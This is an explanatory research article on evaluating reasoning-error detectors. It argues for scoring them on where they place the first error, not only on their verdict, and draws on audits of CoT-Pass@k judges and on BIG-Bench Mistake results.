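# Scoring detectors of flawed reasoning on where the error is, not only on whether there is one

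## Why a correct verdict can be a guess

A detector of flawed reasoning reads a worked solution to a problem and judges whether the reasoning is sound. Most current detectors are language models, and most of the solutions they read come from other language models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers compare detectors by running them on solutions that people have already marked. The obvious score is how often the detector agrees with the markers on whether a solution is sound. Under this score, a detector that rejects a flawed solution because it objects to a correct line gets the same credit as one that finds the mistake. Other scoring rules give credit for rejecting a flawed solution only if the detector also locates the error, and this can change how detectors rank.

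Suppose a shop sells notebooks at $4 each and takes 10% off any order above $50. Ana buys 15 notebooks and pays with a $100 bill. How much change does she get?

1. Fifteen notebooks at $4 each cost $60.
2. $60 is above $50, so the discount applies.
3. Ten percent of $60 is $10.
4. Ana therefore pays $60 − $10 = $50.
5. Her change is $100 − $50 = $50.

Step 3 is wrong (10% of $60 is $6), and the right change is $46. Each numbered line here is a *step*. As Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) explain in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, text from language models is often split into steps at sentence ends or blank lines, so the amount of reasoning in one step varies. The detector's *verdict* is its yes-or-no answer on whether the whole solution is sound, and its *location* is the step where it places the first error. For Ana's change, the right verdict is "flawed" and the right location is step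 3.

Suppose a detector rejects this solution because of step 2, wrongly objecting that a $60 order is too small for the discount. Its verdict is right, but it would also have rejected the corrected solution for the same bad reason.

Reasoning is labeled "flawed" if a single step is wrong, even if the final answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 cases with a flaw and a correct answer, and classed only two as real failures of the argument behind the answer. The other errors were in side remarks, in branches that the model explored or later repaired, or in calculations that did not affect the conclusion.

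### Why the target is the first error

The subtraction in steps 4 and 5 is correct, but it uses a wrong number, and graders differ on whether such steps count as wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts any step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect. School and university markers often give "error carried forward" credit, which takes judgment to apply. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with expert markers on students' mathematics, describes a judge that spotted the error and then gave too much credit to the work built on it. Under either rule, step 3 is the first error. Asking only for the first error therefore avoids the disagreement about later steps, although people sometimes disagree about which error comes first.

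In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped their step labels at the first mistake, partly to keep labelling costs down. They reasoned that, without a final answer that is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. That is true of a careful person who reads line by line, but a machine can output "flawed" without having found any mistake.

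### Where verdicts and locations come from

Detectors come in two main designs. One is the process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict, after each step, whether that step was correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) converts such scores into an error location by choosing the first step that scores below 0.5. If no step does, the verdict is "sound".

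The rule for combining step scores can change the verdict. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to rank whole solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, so applying the 0.5 cutoff to that product would reject a solution in which no single step looks wrong.

A critic model is a general language model told to check a solution and report its errors. In *OPV* (2025), for instance, the critic must give the number of the wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct, followed by a brief reason. Critics can also judge a solution as a whole, without locating errors.

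How much a wrong location matters depends on how the verdict is used. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem, used a detector to discard the ones it judged incorrect, and measured how many of the remaining solutions had the right answer. Filtering like this uses only the verdict, so a detector can reject bad solutions for the wrong reasons without harming the result, as long as its verdicts remain correct.

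A detector's mistakes matter more in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and a reward signal strengthens whatever scored well. People cannot audit every attempt, as Pandit and colleagues point out, so on problems without an easily checked answer a detector has to supply the reward, often step by step. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes two ways bad verdicts could distort training, though it measures neither. Accepting deficient work may reinforce it, and rejecting good work withholds credit and can slow learning. When individual steps are rewarded, placing the error at the wrong step also penalizes correct work and may leave the real mistake unpenalized.

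The location of an error also matters for revision. In the olympiad-solving system of *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a verifier writes a bug report on each draft and a model uses the report to rewrite the draft. A report about the wrong line may lead the model to change the wrong line, which is presumably one reason the system has an optional stage for reviewing the reports.

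Locating the error also matters for overseeing AI systems whose work approaches or exceeds what people can do. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave such oversight as their motive for creating the *ProcessBench* benchmark. A person who could not solve a problem may still be able to check one disputed step, provided the detector has picked the right one.

### Three outcomes on a flawed solution

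Faced with a flawed solution whose first error the markers have recorded, a detector can do one of three things:

- reject it and name the recorded step. Call the share of flawed solutions with this outcome L, for location accuracy;
- reject it and name some other step. Call this share M, for mislocated rejection;
- pass it as sound. These are the misses, and their share is 1 − L − M.

For sound solutions, the only number needed is S, the share that the detector passes. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinctions and call the three outcomes for flawed solutions true rejection, inaccurate step identification and false acceptance.

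Both Zhou studies report a "true negative rate", but they define it differently. In the 2025 study it is how often the detector rejects solutions with a wrong final answer, for whatever reason, while in the 2026 study it is how often the detector names the right step. Only the 2025 figure therefore includes rejections that name the wrong step.

Some rejections that point to the wrong step are better than blind guesses. An objection to step 2 of the notebook solution is a false alarm that happens to fall on a flawed solution. An objection to step 5 could have a better basis, since the detector may have calculated $46 itself, seen that the solution ends with $50, and marked the last step as the error. That detector has correctly found that the answer is wrong, but it hasn't found the mistake in the reasoning. If the flawed reasoning had led to the right answer by accident, the detector would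 have had no reason to object.

The scores follow directly:

- balanced verdict accuracy = (S + L + M) / 2
- joint balanced accuracy = (S + L) / 2
- joint F1 = 2SL / (S + L)

"Balanced" means that sound and flawed solutions each make up half of the score, however many of each are in the test set. Under the two joint metrics, a flawed solution earns credit only when the verdict and location are both right. M is therefore exactly the credit given under verdict scoring but not under joint scoring, and the two balanced accuracies always differ by M/2.

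Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of S and L, so it is low when either number is low. It cannot exceed twice the smaller of the two. A detector with S = 90% and L = 20% has a joint balanced accuracy of 55% but a joint F1 of only 33%, whereas a detector with 50% on both scores 50% on either metric. The two joint metrics can therefore rank the same detectors differently. The name is a little confusing, since "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity.

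### How two detectors trade places

Suppose a test set has 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions, each ten steps long. Detector A rejects solutions readily. Detector B accepts more of the flawed solutions than A does, but it usually identifies the error in the ones it rejects.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions passed (S) | 70 | 80 |
| Flawed solutions rejected (L + M) | 90 | 70 |
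| … at the right step (L) | 30 | 60 |
| … at a wrong step (M) | 60 | 10 |
| Balanced verdict accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Joint balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Joint F1 | 42% | 68.6% |

A scores five points higher on verdicts, but twenty points lower on joint balanced accuracy and almost twenty-seven points lower on joint F1. When A rejects a flawed solution, it identifies the wrong step two thirds of the time.

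The general condition for a reversal between the two balanced accuracies is short. A must lead on S + L + M while B leads on S + L, which happens exactly when

M(A) − M(B) > [S(B) + L(B)] − [S(A) + L(A)] > 0.

A's lead in mislocated rejections (M) has to exceed B's lead in everything that joint scoring counts (S + L). Here A's lead is 50 points and B's is 40.

This happens with real models. Li, Lin and Ye (2026), in *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content*, tested ten models on a related task, judging from views of a 3D object whether it meets a stated requirement. The model gives an explanation instead of a step number, and when it correctly rejects an object, a second model compares the explanation with a reference. The resulting score is joint balanced accuracy with the explanation in place of the location. Gemini-3.8-Flash beat GPT-5.6-Sol on verdicts alone, 68.4% to 64.9%, but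 lost when explanations were scored too, 57.8% to 59.6%. Doubling each model's drop gives its M, about 21 points for Gemini and 11 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Gemini's lead of about ten points in M is larger than GPT-5.6-Sol's lead of 3.6 in S + L, so Gemini wins on verdicts alone.

Across all ten models, 36.5% of the 9,488 correct rejections failed the explanation check. The checker is also a model, but its judgments matched people's in 91% of a sample of 300. Where they differed, the checker was more often too lenient than too harsh.

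The share can be far worse. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, had GPT-4o-mini check its own answers to 200 graduate-level science questions and 200 competition mathematics problems, and a stronger model judged the checks. GPT-4o-mini identified the actual error in only about a quarter of its correct rejections (25.3% in science, 25.6% in mathematics). It is a small, older model, so these results don't show how well the best current detectors perform. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the 3D study, has an M of about 7 points in that study.

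### What guessing scores

These percentages mean little without a chance level, the score that a stated guessing rule would get on the same data. Three rules cover most of the ways a score can mislead. The table assumes that each solution has ten steps and that the first error is equally likely to be at any of them. Its first column also assumes that 85% of the solutions are flawed.

| Guessing rule | Plain verdict accuracy | Balanced verdict accuracy | Joint balanced accuracy | Joint F1 |
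|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin; if rejecting, name a random step | 50% | 50% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Reject everything, naming a random step | 85% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Pass everything | 15% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the easiest score to inflate. A detector that rejects everything scores 85% here. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a rater who scores 90% by accepting every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time. Balancing the classes removes this advantage, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) notes that a verifier that always rejects then scores 50%. Some benchmarks also rescale the result. *VerifierBench* (2026) doubles balanced accuracy and subtracts 100, so that constant verdicts score 0 and perfect ones score 100.

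No such rescaling works for joint balanced accuracy, because the guessing rules no longer get the same score. The coin-flipper, who names the right step in only 5% of flawed solutions, scores 27.5%. Passing every solution scores 50%, the same as detector A, because S is then 100% and that alone is enough for 50%. Likewise, a model that accepted every candidate on the 3D benchmark would score 50% with explanations counted, and four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested score below that.

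Joint F1 closes this gap. Both constant rules score zero, and the coin-flipper gets 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, on ten-step solutions. The coin-flipper would get nearly 17% on five-step solutions and under 5% on twenty-step ones. A blind guesser does best by passing a share 1/(1 + √n) of n-step solutions, which yields a joint F1 of 2/(1 + √n)², or 11.5% at ten steps. Real errors are not spread evenly over the steps, so a guesser who knows where they tend to fall can score even higher.

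Some real detectors score no better. On the olympiad-level solutions of Hard2Verify, which average a little over nine steps, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B passed 88.1% of the sound solutions and located the error in 4.4% of the flawed ones. Its joint F1 is 8.4%, slightly less than a coin would get, even though the plain average of the two rates is a respectable-looking 46%.

### A precedent in fact-checking

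Tying credit for a verdict to its grounds predates all of these benchmarks. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that a system must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. A "supported" or "refuted" label counts only if the system also returns a complete set of sentences that justifies it. The baseline system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. In a public competition on the same task, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), one entry ranked seventh of the 24 listed systems on label accuracy (57.32%) but 22nd on the joint score, which also requires correct evidence (22.89%). The joint score had a loophole much like the one in joint balanced accuracy, because "not enough information"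 needs no evidence. Giving that label to every claim scores 33.33%, more than the original baseline. The score could also penalise correct answers. Thorne and colleagues checked 961 of the baseline's failures by hand and found that in 21.85% of them it had retrieved evidence that the annotators had missed.

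## Judges that follow the final answer: an audit of CoT-Pass@k

A detector can reject the notebook solution by working out the right change itself, without checking any of the steps. This shortcut cannot catch flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer. The metric CoT-Pass@k relies on a detector to catch such reasoning.

### What CoT-Pass@k counts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem has the right final answer. If a model writes n solutions and r of them have the right answer, the estimate is

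Pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions out of n. The formula ignores how a solution got to its answer.

Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning on final answers helps a model on its first try, but that the original "base" model catches up when both get enough tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning, and thought that counting them had misled people about training. In one of their cases, the base model Qwen2.5-32B gave the right answer, 480, to a competition problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. But it assumed that the rhombus was a square, and it put the crossing point of the diagonals on the hyperbola, although the problem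 puts it at the origin.

CoT-Pass@k ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) uses the same formula as Pass@k but replaces r with the number of solutions that have the right answer and whose reasoning a judge approves. A judge is a critic model that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions, 8 have the right answer, and the judge approves 2 of those. Pass@8 is 68% and CoT-Pass@8 is 24%. At k = 64 both are 100%, because one approved solution is enough.

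Under CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school math competition. Wen and colleagues judged each solution by running a small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B ("R1-distill" below), three times. They checked some of its judgments by hand and called their reliance on it a key limitation.

Only solutions with correct final answers can count towards CoT-Pass@k. A judge that only checked the final answer would approve all of them, and the metric would equal Pass@k.

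### How the audit worked

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging step by damaging correct solutions in controlled ways. They used five sets of problems:

- the thirty AIME 2026 problems in English
- the same thirty problems in Portuguese
- the same thirty problems in Turkish
- 32 problems from the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad
- 166 problems from Portuguese national exams

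Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the solutions. For each model and problem set, the auditors drew 72 solutions with right answers, 720 in all. They kept an unedited copy of each as a control and made four damaged copies, which gave 3,600 copies in total.

Simple text substitution produced the damage, so the auditors did not have to trust another model to write the errors. The correct version of Ana's solution has a discount of $6, a payment of $54 and change of $46. The four edits would do roughly this to it:

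- **Wrong intermediate number:** step 3 gives the discount as $7, but step 4 still subtracts $6 and the answer is still $46.
- **Truncation:** the last quarter of the reasoning disappears, and the answer of $46 follows directly.
- **Wrong final answer:** the working still arrives at $46, but the stated answer is $47.
- **Consistent wrong answer:** every $46 becomes $47, so the last step is $100 − $54 = $47 and the answer agrees with it.

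The wrong numbers were near misses, such as a value off by one or two or with two digits swapped. The intermediate error always fell between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution.

Three judges read every copy: R1-distill, the larger Qwen3.6-35B and the much larger DeepSeek V4-Flash. They got the original prompt, which asks for errors in the reasoning even if the final answer is correct. For the Turkish and Portuguese problems, the auditors added a note about language. Each judge gave three judgments per copy, and the majority decided. These are the shares of solutions that the judges accepted:

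| Version of the solution | Final answer | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | right | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Wrong intermediate number | right | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Truncation | right | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrong final answer | wrong | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Consistent wrong answer | wrong | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

### What each comparison isolates

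The first two rows differ only in one number inside the reasoning, so any drop in acceptance would have to come from reading the steps. Acceptance doesn't drop, and the data rule out a change in either direction of more than about 1.5 points for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, and more than 5 points for R1-distill. Stricter voting doesn't help either. When all three judgments had to be approvals, R1-distill accepted 36% of the unedited solutions and 42% of those with a wrong intermediate number.

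Truncation causes drops of 8, 6 and 3 points. It leaves a visible break in the text, so the break, rather than the missing argument, may cause some of this small effect.

Changing only the final answer lowers acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. For R1-distill, the judge that Wen and colleagues chose, acceptance falls by only 20 points, and it still accepts 71% of the altered solutions. R1-distill is therefore poor at checking answers as well as steps.

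This edit makes the answer wrong and also makes it inconsistent with the working. The consistent version keeps the answer wrong but restores the match. It damages more of the reasoning, so a judge that checked the mathematics should accept it less often. Yet acceptance rises by 6 points for V4-Flash and by 20 for Qwen3.6. It falls for R1-distill, and for V4-Flash on the Turkish olympiad alone.

Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between reasoning and answer dominates the verdicts of the two larger judges, which seems too strong, especially for V4-Flash. It accepts 93% of the unedited solutions but only 25% of the consistently wrong ones, even though reasoning and answer agree in both. Its verdicts therefore depend more on whether the answer is right than on whether it matches the working. The judge may be solving the problem itself or detecting the broken calculation just before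 the answer, but acceptance rates don't show which.

The results were similar across languages. On the thirty AIME problems, acceptance in Turkish and Portuguese was never more than 6.3 points below English. But the two models reasoned in English or a mixture of languages even when the problem was in another language, so the audit is a weak test of how judges handle non-English reasoning.

### How a test set can hide the problem

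Many test sets would not reveal any of this. If the sound half of a test is the 720 unedited solutions and the flawed half is the 720 consistently wrong ones, balanced verdict accuracy is 84% for V4-Flash, 72% for Qwen3.6 and 64% for R1-distill. If the flawed half is instead the solutions with a wrong intermediate number, the same judges score 50%, 50% and 49%, no better than chance.

In the first test, every flawed solution has a wrong final answer and every sound one has a right answer, so a judge that checks only the final answer would score 100%. On natural solutions, including those in ProcessBench, that judge's verdict score depends on how many flawed solutions end with the right answer.

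### Do stronger models do this too?

None of the judges in the audit is a leading laboratory's best model. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. They altered mathematics problems and solutions so that the reasoning was invalid but the answer was still correct. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the solution's steps, deleted an essential step or had a model write a circular argument. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

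All nine models judged at least 90.5% of solutions correctly when the reasoning and answer were both good, and at least 97.4% when both were bad. When the reasoning was bad but the answer was good, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 51.6%, and that of the best model, Claude Fable 5, fell to 83.4%. People recruited online scored 74.5% on these solutions, not far below the 80.8% they scored when solving problems themselves.

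Some of these flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation the student had not written. But the solution does mention that 20 plus its double is 60, and a generous teacher might accept that. Deleted steps are also debatable, since every proof leaves something out, and the human graders were close to chance on them.

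A second experiment gives better evidence that the answer itself affects the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted. Without changing the text, they replaced each model's internal representation of the answer with its representation of an answer one higher. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. The reasoning was the same, so those acceptances had depended on the answer.

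### What happens to the metric

If judges mostly approve solutions with right answers, CoT-Pass@k should be close to Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues compared the two at k = 64, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. The average gap was 19.7 points for four older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for six newer models.

The small gap does not by itself show that the judge is failing. The newer models may reason soundly when they get the answer right. They also tend to produce dozens of right answers to each problem they solve, and at k = 64 the judge needs to approve only one of them for the problem to count.

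The larger gap is harder to explain if the judge ignores reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the older models' and 94.8% of the newer models'. Something other than a wrong answer must have made it reject more of the older models' solutions.

Some apparent rejections have nothing to do with errors. When Gemma 4 judged the newer models' long reasoning, the average gap was 5.7 points. Many of Gemma 4's judgments hit their length limit before reaching a verdict, so they could not count as approvals. Treating them as approvals removes 92.7% of the gap.

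### Are injected errors like natural ones?

The most serious doubt about the audit concerns the wrong intermediate number. The solution carries on with the right value, so the mistake looks like a typo. The auditors did not check by hand how much each altered number mattered, and some may have been in side calculations, like several of the harmless errors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. On the competition problems, the median solution also had at least 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a lot of text to search for one changed digit.

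Taşaltı and colleagues reply that leniency towards slips can't explain why two judges prefer the consistent wrong answer. That is fair, but their reply doesn't explain why judges miss intermediate numbers. They also argue that if their edits are too mild, the judges check even less than the audit suggests. This seems backwards, since a judge that overlooks a trivial slip might still catch a serious mistake.

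*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found a different result with a different kind of edit. It started from 450 correct solutions with a median of 13 steps and had a language model rewrite one middle step in each so that it no longer followed from the step before. The other steps and the answer stayed the same. Asked to name the first bad step, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini flagged an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, so they were not just following the answer. But they also flagged 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so part of that success comes from a tendency to flag errors in any solution.

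Natural errors also provide some evidence. In the rhombus case, the final answer was right, but R1-distill still correctly objected that a rhombus need not be a square. Wen and colleagues chose that case to illustrate their point, so it shows only that the judge can catch such an error.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) has a more systematic check, which approaches the question from the other side. The researchers sampled 90 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B that had the right final answer but in which a 7-billion-parameter evaluator had flagged a step. They then read the first flagged step in each:

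| What the flagged step contained | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error that the solution never corrected | 32 | 35.6% |
| A real error that the solution later corrected | 8 | 8.9% |
| Correct reasoning | 21 | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 | 18.9% |
| Text that had been split into steps badly | 12 | 13.3% |

Of the 90 flags, 40 (44.4%) pointed to real errors. One flagged solution, for example, rejects the origin as an intersection of two circles that both pass through it. A score based on final answers would count all 90 flags as false alarms, including the 40 correct ones. The check covers only solutions that the evaluator flagged, so it does not measure how many natural errors the evaluator missed.

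### Acceptance is not location

The audit records whether a judge accepts a solution, not where the judge places the error. Judges are instructed to list problems before giving a verdict, but the auditors did not score those lists, so they cannot divide rejections of flawed solutions into L and M.

The acceptance rates still limit L. V4-Flash accepted 93.1% of the solutions with a wrong intermediate number, so it can have located the error in at most 6.9%. Even if it named the right step every time it rejected one, its joint F1 would be about 13%. The maximum joint F1 is under 4% for Qwen3.6 and about 15% for R1-distill. The true figures are probably lower, because the judges rejected unedited solutions about as often as edited ones.

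Mittal and Arike did measure location. o4-mini flagged 94.2% of the altered solutions but named the exact step in only 68.0%, so its M is about 26 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 88.4% and named the exact step in 55.8%, an M of about 33 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's misses were often close, since the step it named was on average about one and a half steps from the altered one.

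## BIG-Bench Mistake: the same models scored on verdict and on location

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues at Google and Cambridge scored the same detectors on verdicts and on locations, using errors that a model had made by itself. They released the dataset as BIG-Bench Mistake and tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo) and two from Google (PaLM 2 Unicorn and Gemini Pro). All five models are long superseded, but the gap between their verdict and location scores is still instructive.

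### The solutions and their labels

The dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn to five kinds of puzzle:

- **Word sorting:** put a list of words in alphabetical order.
- **Tracking shuffled objects:** work out who holds what after a series of swaps.
- **Logical deduction:** work out the order of some objects from clues.
- **Multistep arithmetic:** evaluate a long expression.
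- **Dyck languages:** close a string of open brackets in the right order.

For the first four tasks, at least three people checked each solution, stopping at the first wrong step, and the majority label counted. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The annotators could see the correct answer, which presumably made mistakes easier to spot. A program labelled most of the Dyck solutions by comparing each step with the correct one.

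Tyen and colleagues chose 300 solutions for each of the first four tasks, 255 with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one, so that the annotators would find many mistakes in the time they spent.

They prompted the detectors in three ways:

- **Whole solution:** the model reads everything and gives the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there is none.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the solution up to one step and says whether that step is correct. It does this separately for every step, and the first objection is the location.
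- **Step by step with reasoning:** the same, but the model writes out its check of each step before answering.

The location score is the share of all solutions for which the detector gives exactly the recorded answer, either the right step or "no mistake". It is therefore the average of S and L, weighted by the numbers of sound and flawed solutions.

The verdict score uses the same outputs but ignores the step number. It is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts and gives more weight to the more common class. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the verdict is right when given) and recall (the share of solutions that should receive the verdict and do).

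### Two rankings of the same models

On logical deduction, the two GPT-4 models change places depending on the score and the prompt:

| Prompt | Score | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | Verdict (weighted F1) | 86.46 | 84.54 |
| Whole solution | Location | 21.33 | 40.67 |
| Step by step | Verdict (weighted F1) | 81.79 | 83.38 |
| Step by step | Location | 75.00 | 67.67 |

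With the whole-solution prompt, GPT-4-Turbo is two points ahead on verdicts and nineteen behind on location. When prompted step by step, it is behind on verdicts and ahead on location. A user who chose a prompt for GPT-4-Turbo by verdict score would also choose the wrong one, since the whole-solution prompt scores almost five points higher on verdicts but gets the location right less than a third as often.

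The published scores also give a lower limit for GPT-4-Turbo's mislocated rejections. To get a verdict score of 86.46, it must have rejected at least 209 of the 300 solutions. It accepted all the sound solutions and correctly located the error in about 21% of the flawed ones, so its M was at least 49 points.

The most extreme case is on shuffled objects. Prompted step by step, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a verdict score of 77.61, ahead of GPT-4 (75.69) and GPT-4-Turbo (74.31), but its location score is 1.67, compared with 65.33 for GPT-4 and 61.67 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo rejected all 40 sound solutions and found the error in 5 of the 260 flawed ones.

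### The verdict score had a different target

Tyen and colleagues scored verdicts against whether the final answer was right, not against whether the solution contained a mistake. In one of their examples, PaLM 2 has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, but the final list has all four words in the right order. A detector that rejects the solution because of step 4 has located the mistake correctly, but its rejection counts as an error in the verdict score.

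This happens a lot on logical deduction, where 294 of the 300 solutions contain a mistake but only 255 have a wrong answer. At least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers are therefore flawed. Consider a perfect detector, which finds every mistake and never raises a false alarm:

- It rejects 294 solutions, of which at most 255 have wrong answers, so its F1 for wrong answers is at most 92.9.
- It passes only 6 of the 45 solutions with right answers, so its F1 for right answers is at most 23.5.
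- The weighted average is at most 82.5.

GPT-4-Turbo's 86.46 is higher than that. So the reversals on logical deduction come partly from using two different standards of correctness, and they don't show which model gave better verdicts on the reasoning itself.

Word sorting is a fairer comparison, because a perfect detector could score about 96. When the models check solutions step by step, GPT-4-Turbo scores 86.68 on verdicts and 33.00 on location, while GPT-4 scores 85.12 and 44.33. The 1.6-point difference on verdicts could easily be luck with 300 solutions, but GPT-4 is also eleven points better on location.

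### What a lopsided test set does

Only six of the logical-deduction solutions are sound, so the location score on that task depends almost entirely on L. A detector could reject every sound solution and lose only two points.

Joint F1 has the opposite problem, since it gives those six sound solutions as much influence as the other 294. Prompted step by step, GPT-4-Turbo accepted five of the six and located 74.8% of the errors, for a joint F1 of 78.9%. GPT-4 accepted all six and located 67.0%, for 80.2%. Accepting the sixth would have raised GPT-4-Turbo's joint F1 to 85.6% and put it ahead, so balancing the classes in the formula doesn't make up for having so few sound solutions.

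The verdict score has its own distortion, because 85% of the final answers are wrong and always answering "incorrect" therefore earns a weighted F1 of 78. Of the 60 verdict scores that Tyen and colleagues report across models, tasks and prompts, 40 are below 78. PaLM 2 Unicorn scored above 78 once in fifteen attempts.

A score below 78 does not always mean that a detector is worse than a guesser. Some models scored low because they passed nearly every solution, which lowers the score on this test set. On word sorting with the whole-solution prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed all the sound solutions but located no errors, and its verdict score was 6.58.

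Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo's location score is 11.33, slightly above Gemini Pro's 10.67, because the sound solutions it accepted as correct make up 11% of the set. Gemini Pro located 6.4% of the errors but accepted only 44% of the sound solutions. Joint F1 separates the two models more sensibly, giving 0% to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 11% to Gemini Pro.

### Why more checks raise false alarms

Checking each step separately usually finds more errors, but it also rejects more sound solutions. GPT-4's results on Dyck languages show the trade-off clearly:

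| Prompt | S | L | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 98.4% | 7.4% | 14% |
| Step by step | 78.6% | 40.8% | 54% |
| Step by step with reasoning | 13.8% | 43.9% | 21% |

Tyen and colleagues suggest that more calls to the model make at least one objection more likely, because each call has some chance of producing one. If a detector wrongly objects to a correct step with probability p, and its checks are independent, it passes a sound solution of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Dyck solutions average 24.5 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would give an S of about 78%, and a rate of 8% would give about 13%. Both values are close to GPT-4's two step-by-step results.

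False alarms also lower L. The first step a model objects to counts as its location for the error, so a model that wrongly objects to step 3 gets no credit for finding the real error at step 10.

Real checks aren't independent, however. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models judged their own answers. With one check, they accepted 66.9% of right answers. With nine checks, where any one objection was enough to reject an answer, they accepted 30.9%. Independent checks would have accepted only about 3%, so the checks must often have made the same mistake. When rejection required all nine checks to object, the models accepted 94.6% of right answers but rejected only 34.7% of wrong ones.

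Written reasoning has no consistent effect on GPT-4's location score. It raises the score from 65.33 to 90.67 on shuffled objects, but cuts it from 67.67 to 10.33 on logical deduction.

### Repairing an error from its location

Tyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could repair a solution given the error's location but no explanation of what was wrong. PaLM 2 Unicorn, which had written the solutions, kept every step before the recorded error, wrote a new version of the wrong step and continued to a new answer. The researchers used random sampling for the replaced step and allowed up to eight tries to get a different one.

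As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right, and the share of right answers that became wrong:

| Task | Average steps | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
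| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Scoring location matters in practice because a system that detects only that a solution is flawed has to guess where to restart. Restarting from the true error location repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random one, with the largest advantage on the longest solutions.

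The control's random choice could also be "no mistake", which left the solution unchanged, so the control doesn't test location alone. If every option was equally likely, this happened to about 16% of the shuffled-object solutions but only 4% of the Dyck ones. It can't explain much of the gap on Dyck languages, which is the widest.

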